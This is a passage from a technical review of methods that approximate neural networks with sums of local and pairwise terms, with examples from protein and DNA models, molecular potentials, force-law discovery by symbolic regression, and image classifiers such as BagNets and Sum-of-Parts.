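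These results show that the tables contain structural information, but they don't measure fidelity, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well a pairwise model built from the tables reproduces ESM-2's logits. The tables are also specific to one sequence. Because ESM-2 isn't a Potts model, starting from another protein, or even another version of the same protein, can give different tables.

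The researchers tested how much the pair effects depend on the rest of the sequence by hiding most of it. They gave ESM-2 only two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed the neighbouring amino acids. In the bacterial protein SusD, the contact predictor found no contact between two helices with 13 extra amino acids on the outer side of each segment, but recovered the contact completely with 14. Such jumps were common. Among pairs of nearby segments whose contact reappeared, 82 per cent regained more than half of the original signal when a single amino acid was added on each side.

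Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing the same number of random positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores interactions between short motifs and looks up an interaction when it detects both motifs. As a local function, such an interaction has a high order, because the pair term appears only when many neighbouring amino acids are right. The size of ESM-2 supports their conclusion, since a complete set of pair tables for each of about 20,000 protein families would need about 261 billion numbers, and the version in the contact test has 3 billion parameters.

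### Surrogates around one DNA sequence

Networks that read DNA usually predict a measurement instead of a probability, such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that regulate genes. Their inputs can be very long. Enformer, one of the best-known, takes 393,216 bases, far too many for a complete set of pair tables. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, therefore fit a surrogate around one sequence at a time. Their method, SQUID, makes 100,000 variants of the sequence by changing each base with a probability of 10 per cent, queries the network on all of them, and fits

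$$\varphi(x)=\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}(x_i,x_j),\qquad \hat y=g(\varphi(x))$$

The pair terms are optional. The function g is a flexible curve made of 50 S-shaped pieces, and SQUID fits it at the same time as the terms. It has the same purpose as a link function, but SQUID learns its shape from the network's outputs. A third component, the noise model, describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around ŷ, and it allows this scatter to vary with the output level. The network's outputs aren't random, so the scatter is the part of them that the surrogate can't explain.

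The curve matters because many genomic networks saturate. In a network that predicts accessibility, almost any two changes to TGAGTCA, the seven bases that the protein AP-1 binds to, reduced the output to near its background level, so a third change had little further effect. For one representative sequence, the squared correlation between the surrogate and the network was 0.58 without the curve and 0.86 with it.

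Seitz and colleagues compared SQUID with other methods that assign a score to each base. Across 50 places in the human genome that contain the AP-1 site, SQUID's scores varied least from place to place, and tests on other binding proteins and networks gave similar results. But consistency is weaker evidence than fidelity, because a method that returned the same scores everywhere would be perfectly consistent. In another test, the researchers kept training a network long after its performance on new data had levelled off, and SQUID's scores changed less than those of three other methods.

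The most useful comparison used laboratory measurements of the effects of single-base changes in 15 disease-related regions. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured effects. In the "direct prediction" column, the predicted effect is the network's output after the change minus its output before.

| Network | Gradient | Direct prediction | Additive surrogate without curve | SQUID |
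|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

SQUID's surrogate models predicted the measurements better than the networks they were extracted from. Seitz and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since each surrogate averages over many variants and so ignores small fluctuations in the network that probably don't reflect biology. Ignoring these fluctuations improves predictions of mutation effects but makes the surrogate a less accurate description of the network.

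### Pair terms and the saturation curve

Leaving out the curve can also create false interactions. Suppose a sequence has three binding sites, and the output is 10 with all three intact, 4 with any one removed, and 2 with any two removed. Removing one site lowers the output by 6, so an additive model predicts that removing two lowers it by 12. The actual drop is 8, so the model needs a pair term of +4 for each pair of sites. A sum of site terms passed through a suitable curve fits all these outputs without pair terms.

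Seitz and colleagues found almost this pattern in a sequence with three AP-1 sites. Without the curve, all pairs of sites appeared to interact positively and about equally strongly, but with it, some interactions were positive and others negative. Since the pair terms are now part of φ, they describe the network's output only after φ has passed through g. A different curve could change their sizes and even their signs, so anyone reporting them should also report g.

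The researchers also used the curve when averaging the pair terms over 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites. Changes within the same site interacted positively, because one change is enough to stop binding, so a second does little further damage, whereas changes in different sites interacted negatively, because each site can partly make up for the loss of the other. When the researchers placed binding sites for two other proteins, Nanog and Sox2, in random DNA, the strength of the interaction rose and fell with the distance between the sites, repeating with each turn of the double helix.

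Pair surrogates became hard to compute for sequences longer than about 100 bases. A sequence of 100 bases has 4,950 pairs of positions and about 79,000 pair parameters. Each combination of two base changes appears in only about 110 of the 100,000 variants.

Looking for pair effects takes less computation if one doesn't need a surrogate. In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) change one base and measure how the importance scores of all the others change, much as the categorical Jacobian does for logits. In a simulated task that depended on two binding motifs occurring together, only that pair of motifs had high interaction scores. The scores show where interactions are but don't add up to a prediction.

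### A surrogate for a splicing network

The parts of a DNA sequence don't have to be single bases. Before a cell uses the RNA copy of a gene, it cuts out some stretches, called introns, and joins the remaining ones, called exons. The place where an intron begins is a 5′ splice site. SpliceAI is a network that predicts these sites from the DNA sequence. Liu, Cordero and Kinney (2026), in *PoolParty*, asked how its prediction for a normal site changes when a competing site appears nearby. They describe the competing site by two numbers, its position p and its strength s, and fit

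$$\Delta=f_0+f_1(p)+f_2(s)+f_{12}(p,s)$$

where Δ is the change in SpliceAI's logit at the normal site.

They generated 2,000 competing sites of nine bases each, covering 100 levels of strength, and inserted each one at 100 positions around a splice site in the gene SMN2. For every insertion, they ran a control in which one changed base disabled the competing site. They subtracted the control's logit from the insertion's, which removes most of the effect of simply replacing nine bases. They then averaged these differences over the 20 sites at each strength level, separately for each position, and fitted separate surrogates for insertions in the exon and the intron.

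On held-out combinations of position and strength, R² was 0.82 for the exon and 0.71 for the intron. Competing sites reduced the normal site's logit more when they were in the exon, with the strongest effect about 20 bases before the normal site. Stronger competitors had a larger effect, by an amount that depended on their position. Including the interaction term and allowing curves instead of straight lines both improved the predictions substantially.

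These R² values are for averages of 20 insertions, so they are probably higher than they would be for single insertions. Competing sites with the same strength can still differ in their exact bases, and averaging removes most of the resulting variation before the fit. If that variation were as large as the variation between the averages, a surrogate that explained 82 per cent of the variance between averages would explain only 41 per cent of the variance between single insertions. The surrogate also covers only one splice site in one gene. Testing whether the same curves hold elsewhere would require repeating the experiment in other genes. Software such as PoolParty, or the toolkit for genomic networks described in *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026), should make this easier.

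## Extracting many-body terms and force laws from models of molecules and particles

In a simulation of a liquid or a star cluster, the natural input parts are the particles. Physicists call a term that depends on n particles an n-body term, so its order is n. Simulating molecules requires the potential energy of each arrangement of atoms, because the slope of the energy gives the forces. Calculating this energy with quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train networks, called neural network potentials, to predict it.

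### One energy per atom

Most of these networks are already sums. In 2007 Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello proposed writing the total energy as

$$E=\sum_i E_i(G_i)$$

where Gᵢ is a list of numbers describing the surroundings of atom i, and a network turns this list into an energy. Jaffrelot Inizan, Plé and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable hybrid deep neural networks/polarizable potentials biomolecular simulations including long-range effects*, describe how one such model, ANI, computes the list. Some entries count neighbours at roughly a given distance, and others record the angles between pairs of neighbours. Atoms more than 5.2 ångströms away (about half a nanometre) have no effect. The cost therefore grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and a network trained on small molecules can run on large ones. But the cutoff also leaves out long-range electrical forces, which Jaffrelot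 Inizan and colleagues add from a conventional physical model.

Each term is local in space but can have a high order. In liquid water, a sphere of radius 5.2 ångströms holds about 20 molecules, so one atomic energy can depend on the positions of about 60 atoms at once.

A simpler potential, the embedded-atom model, shows how the high orders arise:

$$E=\sum_{i<j}u(r_{ij})+\sum_i F(\rho_i),\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j\ne i} g(r_{ij})$$

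Here rᵢⱼ is the distance between two atoms, and ρᵢ is the sum of the contributions from atom i's neighbours. Suppose F(ρ) = −√ρ and each neighbour contributes 1. The embedding energy F is then −1 with one neighbour and −1.41 with two. The second neighbour lowers F by only 0.41 instead of 1, so the three atoms have a three-body term of −1.41 + 1 + 1 = 0.59. More neighbours create higher-order terms because the square root is not a polynomial. *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents potentials of this form as explicit formulas that ordinary simulation software can run.

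The split among atoms is not unique either. Adding 2 to the energy of every oxygen atom and subtracting 1 from every hydrogen atom leaves the energy of any amount of water unchanged. An energy shared by two atoms can also be assigned to either one or divided between them. This is gauge freedom again, and training on total energies and forces doesn't remove it. We can therefore learn little from a map of atomic energies about where a molecule is stable. n-body terms computed from the total energy don't have this problem, though they still need a reference.

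### Splitting the energy by relevance

Many newer potentials are graph networks. Each particle is a node, with edges to all neighbours within the cutoff. In each interaction layer, a node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its list of numbers, so after several layers that list can depend on particles well beyond the cutoff. The network then computes an energy for each node and adds up these energies.

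*Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) splits the energy predicted by such networks into contributions from pairs and triplets of particles. The networks model molecules at a coarse-grained level, with one bead replacing a group of atoms. The beads' interactions have to account for the missing atoms, so three-body effects matter more than they would in a model of every atom.

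The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit β has a relevance R_β, which it divides among the units α that feed into it:

$$R_\alpha=\sum_\beta\frac{q_{\alpha\beta}}{\sum_{\alpha'}q_{\alpha'\beta}}\,R_\beta$$

The number q measures how much α contributed to β. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Different definitions of q split the relevance differently. Bonneau and colleagues use one that favours positive contributions.

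In a graph network, relevance also moves between beads, and the method records each route as a walk. With two interaction layers, a walk has three positions, such as i → j → k or i → j → j. The two-body contribution of a pair is the total relevance of the walks that visit both beads and no others, and the three-body contribution of a triplet is computed the same way.

The resulting numbers are not local functions in the sense used so far. In the embedded-atom example, an atom with one neighbour has an embedding energy of −1, and the rule assigns all of it to that neighbour. With four equal neighbours, the energy is −2 and each neighbour gets −0.5. The same pair at the same distance now contributes half as much because of the three other atoms. A "two-body" contribution can therefore contain part of a high-order interaction, and the number of beads on a walk is not the order of a term in the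 functional ANOVA.

### What the contributions showed

Bonneau and colleagues applied the method to liquid methane, liquid water and NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. For each liquid they trained two networks with different designs, PaiNN and SO3Net. In all four networks, the average two-body contribution was strongly repulsive at short distances. For water, it also had an attractive well in both networks, near the distance at which neighbouring molecules are most often found. The networks' design forces the contributions to fade to zero at the cutoff, so this fading is not evidence of learned physics.

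Three-body contributions were close to zero for methane but substantial for water. The most stabilising triplets in water had a largest angle of about 50 to 60 degrees, which the researchers link to molecules sitting in the gaps of water's tetrahedral structure. In a separate test, models with only pair interactions reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong, which supports the finding that three-body terms matter more in water.

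The method also revealed a flaw that the simulations had not. In methane, PaiNN had learned a few stabilising three-body contributions at a distance of 3.15 ångströms, where the beads should repel each other. The training data contained very few such arrangements, and the pair repulsion was ten times stronger, so the simulated liquid still looked right.

For NTL9, the strongest stabilising pairs in the folded state matched the known helix and sheets. The contributions also distinguished two folding pathways found in earlier simulations, by showing which sheet had not yet formed in each. The researchers also changed single amino acids that laboratory experiments had shown to be important. Replacing leucine 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the helix. It also changed the contributions of pairs in a sheet that did not include amino acid 30, which confirms that a pair's contribution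 depends on more than the two amino acids in it.

These contributions are best read as explanations of particular arrangements, and they can't be used to run a simulation. They don't add up to the energy, because the networks use a smooth activation function for which the rule is only approximate, and Bonneau and colleagues give them no energy unit. For NTL9, the contributions also exclude a hand-written part of the energy that covers bonds, angles and close-range repulsion.

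The traditional many-body decomposition produces actual local functions by computing Möbius terms from the energies of isolated groups of beads, with empty space as the baseline. But the networks were trained on dense liquids, and Bonneau and colleagues found the resulting two- and three-body terms noisy and uninformative. A better way to get a usable potential may be to fit pair and triplet functions to the network's energies on realistic arrangements, as Feinauer and colleagues did for protein sequences.

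### Reading a force law from the messages

A graph network can also be designed so that its pair functions are easy to extract. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks to predict the acceleration of each particle in simulations of 4 or 8 particles:

$$a_i=\phi^v\Big(x_i,\;\sum_{j\ne i}\phi^e(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

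Here xᵢ lists the position, velocity, mass and charge of particle i. The message function φᵉ turns each pair of particles into a message, which is a list of numbers, and the node function φᵛ turns the summed messages into an acceleration. This resembles Newton's mechanics, where pairwise forces add up and the total is divided by the mass. But φᵛ may be nonlinear, so the whole formula need not be a sum of pair terms.

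If the network is accurate for any number of particles, however, φᵛ has to be linear in the messages. Leaving mass aside, a single neighbour with message e₁ must give the force φᵛ(e₁), and another with message e₂ must give φᵛ(e₂). Together they must give the sum of the two forces, so

$$\phi^v(e_1+e_2)=\phi^v(e_1)+\phi^v(e_2)$$

When messages have as many components as the force, the node function φᵛ can be inverted and each message is a linear transformation of the true force. Nothing determines which transformation the model learns, because if the message function doubles or rotates every force, φᵛ can halve it or rotate it back without changing the prediction. Longer messages leave even more freedom, since φᵛ can ignore some combinations of components.

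Cranmer and colleagues therefore compared four kinds of network. The standard network had 100 message components, and the bottleneck network had two or three, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation. The other two started with 100 and were trained with a penalty, either on the size of the messages (L1) or on how far noisy messages departed from a standard bell curve (KL). In the table, each number is the R² of a linear fit between the most important message components and the true force, and a tick means the researchers recovered the correct law.

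| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
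| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

A network could predict accurately even when its messages were hard to interpret. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error, but its messages had almost no linear relation to the forces.

### From messages to formulas

The researchers found the laws by symbolic regression, which searches over formulas instead of only fitting the coefficients of one fixed formula. The program starts with random combinations of variables, constants and operations, keeps the ones that fit best, and repeatedly changes and recombines them. It returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and the researchers choose the one that reduces the error most for the complexity it adds.

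For the 1/r² force in two dimensions, approximating the message with a constant gave an average error of 1,570. The formula −184Δy/r² reduced this to 914, and −142m₂Δy/r³ reduced it to 160, where m₂ is the mass of the sending particle and Δx and Δy are the displacements. The second formula divides by r³ because Δy/r gives the direction of the force, which leaves 1/r² for its strength. Including Δx reduced the error to 18, and a more complex formula had the same error.

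The arbitrary linear transformation is visible in the results. For the spring, the program found roughly

$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

This is the correct spring law, but mixes the horizontal and vertical forces in proportions that the network happened to learn.

Searching for a formula directly in the simulation data failed because the program had to find the pair function and the node function together. If each function has a billion candidates, a joint search has 10¹⁸ combinations to consider. A trained network allows a separate search for each function, which reduces the total to two billion candidates. Success also depends on the search program. For the three-dimensional spring with the KL penalty, one program returned a formula without the distance r, while another recovered the law.

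In a variant that predicts energy, Cranmer and colleagues made the output itself a sum of one function per particle and one per pair, so the model is order-two by design. For charged particles, the pair function contained the correct q₁q₂/r plus extra terms that depended only on the charges. These terms don't affect the motion because the charges are constant. The pair function can also absorb energy that belongs to single particles, so they penalised its size during training.

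### A formula for dark matter

The same method produced a formula where nobody knew the law. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a clump of dark matter, called a halo, from the surrounding halos. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos, and the network needed only one message component. The extracted formula is

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{1}{C_2+C_3M_i}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

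where M is a halo's mass and the C's are fitted constants. The divisor in front depends only on halo i, so this is an exact sum of pair terms. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The researchers also repeated the extraction without the densest 20 per cent of halos. The network's error was 0.063 on the halos it had trained on and 0.142 on the ones left out, while the formula's errors were 0.081 and 0.089. This is a good result for the formula as a theory of dark matter, but it also shows that the formula and the network behave differently on dense halos. The researchers had refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, so the formula was no longer purely a description of the network.

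### A newer test of the force laws

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with a fifth kind of network, which starts with 100 message components and gradually removes those that vary least. This network gave formulas of the correct form for all eight components tested, two for each of four force laws, although one formula had a small stray constant and another lacked one direction of the force. The bottleneck also gave correct formulas for all eight. The paper presents pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the number of dimensions in advance. In these runs pruning stopped at exactly two components, so a system of unknown dimension would be a more convincing test.

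The KL results suggest that some successes depend on the particular experiment. In 2020 the KL network yielded the two-dimensional 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, and in the new experiment it was the other way round.

The formulas for both laws also lacked the mass of the receiving particle, m₁. A force proportional to m₁m₂ produces an acceleration proportional to m₂, and the message function can output accelerations instead of forces if the node function passes them on. The predictions are the same either way, so the messages alone can't show that the force depends on m₁ and m₂ in the same way.

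A network whose architecture doesn't separate the pairs may not learn the force law. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Another approach makes every learned part of the network a curve that a person can plot. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection applies its own learned one-variable function, and each unit only adds the results. The design follows a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and one-variable functions, as *Kolmogorov-Arnold graph neural networks for chemically informed prediction tasks on inorganic nanomaterials* (2025) explains.

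A single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is an additive model. Two layers can produce interactions, because the second can turn the sum and difference of two inputs into the product of those inputs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in molecular dynamics* (Nagai and Okumura, 2024) shows that several standard potentials, including the embedded-atom model, have the form of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A deeper network composes sums, so extracting local terms from it still requires expanding the composition.

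To extract a formula, one compares each learned curve with standard functions such as squares, exponentials and sines. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) tested this on six systems with known equations and identified the right type of function in all six. The R² between the standard function and the learned curve ranged from 0.905 for a product of z and its exponential to 0.989 for the exponential and cosine systems. These values are for single curves and don't measure how closely the complete formula matches the network, because errors from one layer enter the next. *Can KAN CANs?* (2025) assembled formulas for the elastic energy of materials in this way, and a few of them predicted energies and stresses less accurately than the original networks.

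Very small networks are easier to convert into formulas. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) used fewer than 50 parameters to predict how reactor vessel steel becomes brittle. The resulting formulas were about as accurate as models experts had tuned by hand. On the paper's wider set of materials data, though, the standard two-layer networks were less accurate on average than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

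## Splitting an image classifier's score into contributions of regions

A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and a single pixel means very little, so the input parts are usually regions. These can be square patches in fixed places or regions that a second network picks for each image. Fixed patches can give a true sum of local functions, but regions picked for each image usually don't, because the choice of regions depends on the whole image.

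### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that scores each patch separately and averages the scores. Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, in which each unit combines a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. The area of the image that a unit depends on therefore grows from layer to layer. Brendel and Bethge took a standard network, ResNet-50, and shrank most of the windows to a single position, so that this area stops growing at q by q pixels. They called the result a BagNet and tried q = 9, 17 and 33. The logit for class c is

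$$\ell_c(x)=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}h_c(x_p)$$

where x_p is the p-th of N overlapping patches. The function h_c is the same for every patch, so the position of a patch in the image makes no difference.

BagNets trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave the correct class one of their five highest scores 80.5 per cent of the time with 17-pixel patches and 87.6 per cent with 33-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about the same as that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Older classifiers that counted hand-designed local features had reached about 75 per cent.

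A map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each part of an image contributes to a BagNet's logit. Much of the score for the class "tench", a large fish, came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because photos of tench often show someone holding the fish up.

### What BagNets suggest about other networks

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets from scratch on the true labels, so a BagNet is not extracted from another network. If a BagNet behaves like another network, this only suggests that the other network may also rely mostly on small regions.

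VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was the closest match. Its logits correlated with those of BagNets at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. At 0.88, the BagNet's logits, suitably rescaled, explain 77 per cent of the variance in VGG-16's. So a sum over 33-pixel patches can fit VGG-16 at least this well on those images, and training a BagNet on VGG-16's logits should give a better fit.

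Brendel and Bethge also scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local textures but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. This shows that VGG-16 makes little use of arrangement, but not that it is additive, since a network could count local features and then combine the counts nonlinearly. (The algorithm doesn't work for the deeper ResNet and DenseNet networks.)

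Additivity needs a different test. The researchers divided each image into a grid and replaced a quarter of the squares, none of them adjacent, with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. In an additive model, the drop in the logit from masking all the squares together equals the sum of the separate drops. For VGG-16, the joint drop and this sum were strongly correlated when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between regions. Correlation is a lenient measure of additivity, because it would be perfect even if the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate drops.

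BagNets and standard networks also did poorly on the same classes, and they depended on similar regions. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 scored highest, about 13 per cent of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its top class fell to 0.26. When they instead chose the squares with the best of four methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself, the probability fell only to 0.38.

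### Distilling a classifier into visual concepts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, start from a trained network and fit a surrogate to its logit:

$$\hat y(x)=b+\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,y_i(x)$$

Here yᵢ measures how strongly a visual concept, such as a head or a wing, is present in the image. A second network, a 152-layer ResNet, computes the weights αᵢ separately for each image. For one photograph of a bird, the surrogate assigned 47 per cent of the score to the torso, 18 per cent to the head and 7 per cent to the wing.

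The researchers tested this on classifiers for six kinds of animal and on a network that predicts 40 attributes of faces. In the animal classifiers, the concepts were the 256 or 512 filters of the last convolutional layer, which had been trained earlier to respond to particular body parts. For faces, they explained the prediction of one attribute, such as "young", in terms of the other 39.

Fitting the surrogate to the logits alone gave nearly all the credit to very few concepts, a failure that Chen and colleagues call "bias-interpreting". If the logit is 5 and two concepts have strengths 2 and 3, weights of 1 and 1 give the right total, but so do 2.5 and 0. Since the weights can change with every image, in the extreme case of this gauge freedom a single concept that is always present could account for every logit perfectly.

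Their remedy is to add a penalty to the distillation error:

$$\text{loss}=\big(f(x)-\hat y(x)\big)^2+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt t}\,L(\alpha,w)$$

The prior weights w, computed from the network's derivatives, roughly estimate how much the network's logit changes when each concept gets stronger. L measures how much the proportions among the weights α differ from those among w. The penalty shrinks as the number of training passes t grows, so w guides the early training and matching the logit matters more later.

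To check the results, the researchers removed all the filter activations for one body part at a time in the dog classifiers and compared the effects with the surrogate's contributions. The average error was 16 per cent of the typical score without the penalty and 9 per cent with it. They also checked the contributions of single filters, but used the prior weights to construct the values they treated as correct. Since the penalty pulls the surrogate towards those weights, the improvement on that check is weak evidence that the contributions are more accurate.

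The surrogates matched the animal classifiers closely, but their fidelity to the face classifiers was mixed. Chen and colleagues report the leftover error as an entropy, assuming it follows a bell curve. If they used natural logarithms, their figures correspond to an R² of about 0.98 or more for the animal classifiers, about 0.6 for "attractive" and 0.96 for "male". With the penalty, the surrogate matched the logit less closely for three of the four face attributes.

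### Sum-of-Parts

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, keep the original network and run it on pieces of the image:

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(x)\,h\big(g_i(x)\odot x\big)$$

The function h is the original network, unchanged. Each mask gᵢ keeps 20 per cent of the image and sets the rest to zero. In an image of 196 patches, it keeps 39, which need not be adjacent. An added attention module selects up to 20 masks for each image. A second module gives each mask a weight cᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly zero.

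For comparison, You and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which runs the network on only the 20 per cent of the input that an existing attribution method scores highest. The table gives the best result among the simpler methods for each task. The second task is to estimate two properties of the universe from simulated maps of its matter, and the third is to judge answers to questions about a text.

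| Task | Measure | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Maps of matter | Mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Questions about texts | Error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

A BagNet had an error rate of 50.1 per cent on the photographs. Sum-of-Parts did much better, but it still made nearly three times as many errors as the vision transformer it was built on. Most of the benefit of using several groups came from the first five.

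The paper reports a perfect fidelity score of 0 for Sum-of-Parts. This score is the difference between the model's prediction and the sum of its own contributions, which must be zero because the model computes its prediction as that sum. The score doesn't measure fidelity to the original network. The error rates alone imply that the original network is right and Sum-of-Parts is wrong on at least 17 per cent of the photographs, so the two models disagree on at least that share. The two added modules were trained on the true labels, so nothing in the training rewarded agreement with the original network's mistakes.

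### What scores for single features can't express

You et al. justify the use of groups with a theorem about scores for single features. Suppose each feature i has a score αᵢ. The *deletion error* for a set of features is the difference between the sum of their scores and the actual drop in the output when those features are set to zero. The *insertion error* is defined the same way for adding features to an input of zeros. The total error adds these up over every possible set.

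When a model computes the AND of two features and both are on, deleting either one lowers the output by 1, so each score should be 1. Deleting both also lowers it by only 1, so the scores should add up to 1. No two scores meet all three conditions, and the total error is at least 1. For insertion, a similar example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with all three features on, where the best scores are 0, 1 and 0, with a total error of 2. Scoring groups of features solves both problems. A group counts as deleted as soon as it loses one member, and as inserted only when it is complete, so the single group {1, 2} with a score of 1 describes the AND exactly.

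The theorem gives a lower bound on the total error for functions of this kind with d features. That the bound grows exponentially is a conjecture, which You and colleagues base on computed values for 2 to 20 features. For deletion from the AND of d features, the growth is easy to confirm. By symmetry, equal scores are as good as any, and the smallest possible total works out to

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

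which nearly doubles with each added feature. But the number of sets doubles too, so the average error per set falls slowly:

| Features | Smallest total deletion error | Sets | Average error per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 9 | 31 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 251 | 1,023 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 184,755 | 1,048,575 | 0.18 |

For insertion, the average error per set is tiny. In the paper's example with 15 features, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 64 over 32,768 sets, or 0.002 per set, because hardly any set contains enough features to change the output. The theorem shows that single-feature scores can't predict every deletion and insertion, but the total error grows exponentially because it is summed over exponentially many sets. The total error doesn't measure how much variance main effects explain.

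The matching positive result is that a polynomial made of m products needs at most m groups. But the groups can be as large as necessary, and a group of all d features is the all-inputs term, which can represent anything. Sum-of-Parts limits each group to a fifth of the image, and the theorem doesn't show whether groups of that size are enough for a real network.

### Weights that depend on the whole image

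Chen and colleagues' surrogate and Sum-of-Parts both have the form of a sum, but their weights depend on the entire image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) point out in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that if the weights in θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … can be any function of the input, the model is nearly as powerful as an unrestricted network and no easier to interpret. Any function F can be written this way by setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and the other weights to zero, as long as x₁ is never zero.

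To solve this, they penalise the difference between the weights and the model's actual slopes, so that near each input the model behaves like a linear one with those weights. This rules out many arbitrary choices of weights, but it doesn't remove interactions. For example, the smaller of two positive numbers, min(x₁, x₂), equals 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ when x₁ is smaller and 0·x₁ + 1·x₂ when x₂ is smaller. The weights match the slopes everywhere except where the numbers are equal, so the penalty is zero. But the contribution of x₁ still depends on x₂. For the input (3, 5), x₂ contributes 0 to the sum, although x₁ has a weight of 1 only because x₂ is larger.

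In Sum-of-Parts, a patch outside every chosen group can similarly affect the prediction by changing which groups the model chooses or how it weights them. A group can therefore contribute different amounts to two images that are identical within that group. The contributions add up to the model's prediction for one image, but they are not functions of their own regions alone, so the total has no fixed order.

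The choice of regions can even reveal the class by itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when one network selects parts of the input and another learns to predict from them, the two can develop a code. The first might select the top left corner for every cat and the top right corner for every dog, and the second could then classify the images correctly whatever the corners contain. Sum-of-Parts makes such a code harder to learn by keeping the original network fixed. In a test by You and colleagues, a convolutional network trained to predict the class from the masks alone was right 0.10 per cent of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, but a linear classifier reached 2.62 per cent. The masks therefore contain a little information about the class, but far too little to explain the accuracy of Sum-of-Parts.

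A selection can also hide an input that matters. *Hide&Seek* (2026) analyses "switch features", which determine how the output depends on the other features. For example, let the output be x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. A selector with access to all three inputs can always show whichever of x₂ and x₃ is the output, and never show x₁. Each explanation then shows only one input, but the function x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃ contains two pair terms.

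One way to prevent this is to select the parts one after another, as *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes. Each choice can depend only on the values of parts already selected, and no choice can be reversed. In the example, the selector has to reveal x₁ before it can determine which of the other two to show. The prediction then depends only on the parts shown, although these still differ between inputs.

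Sum-of-Parts would be a true sum of local functions only if it used the same groups and weights for every image. Each term cᵢh(gᵢ ⊙ x) would then depend only on its own 39 patches. But an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so fixed groups would probably lose much of the accuracy that Sum-of-Parts gains by choosing new groups for each image. BagNets handle objects in different positions by applying the same function to small patches everywhere in the image.

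## Finding the few interactions that matter in one long input

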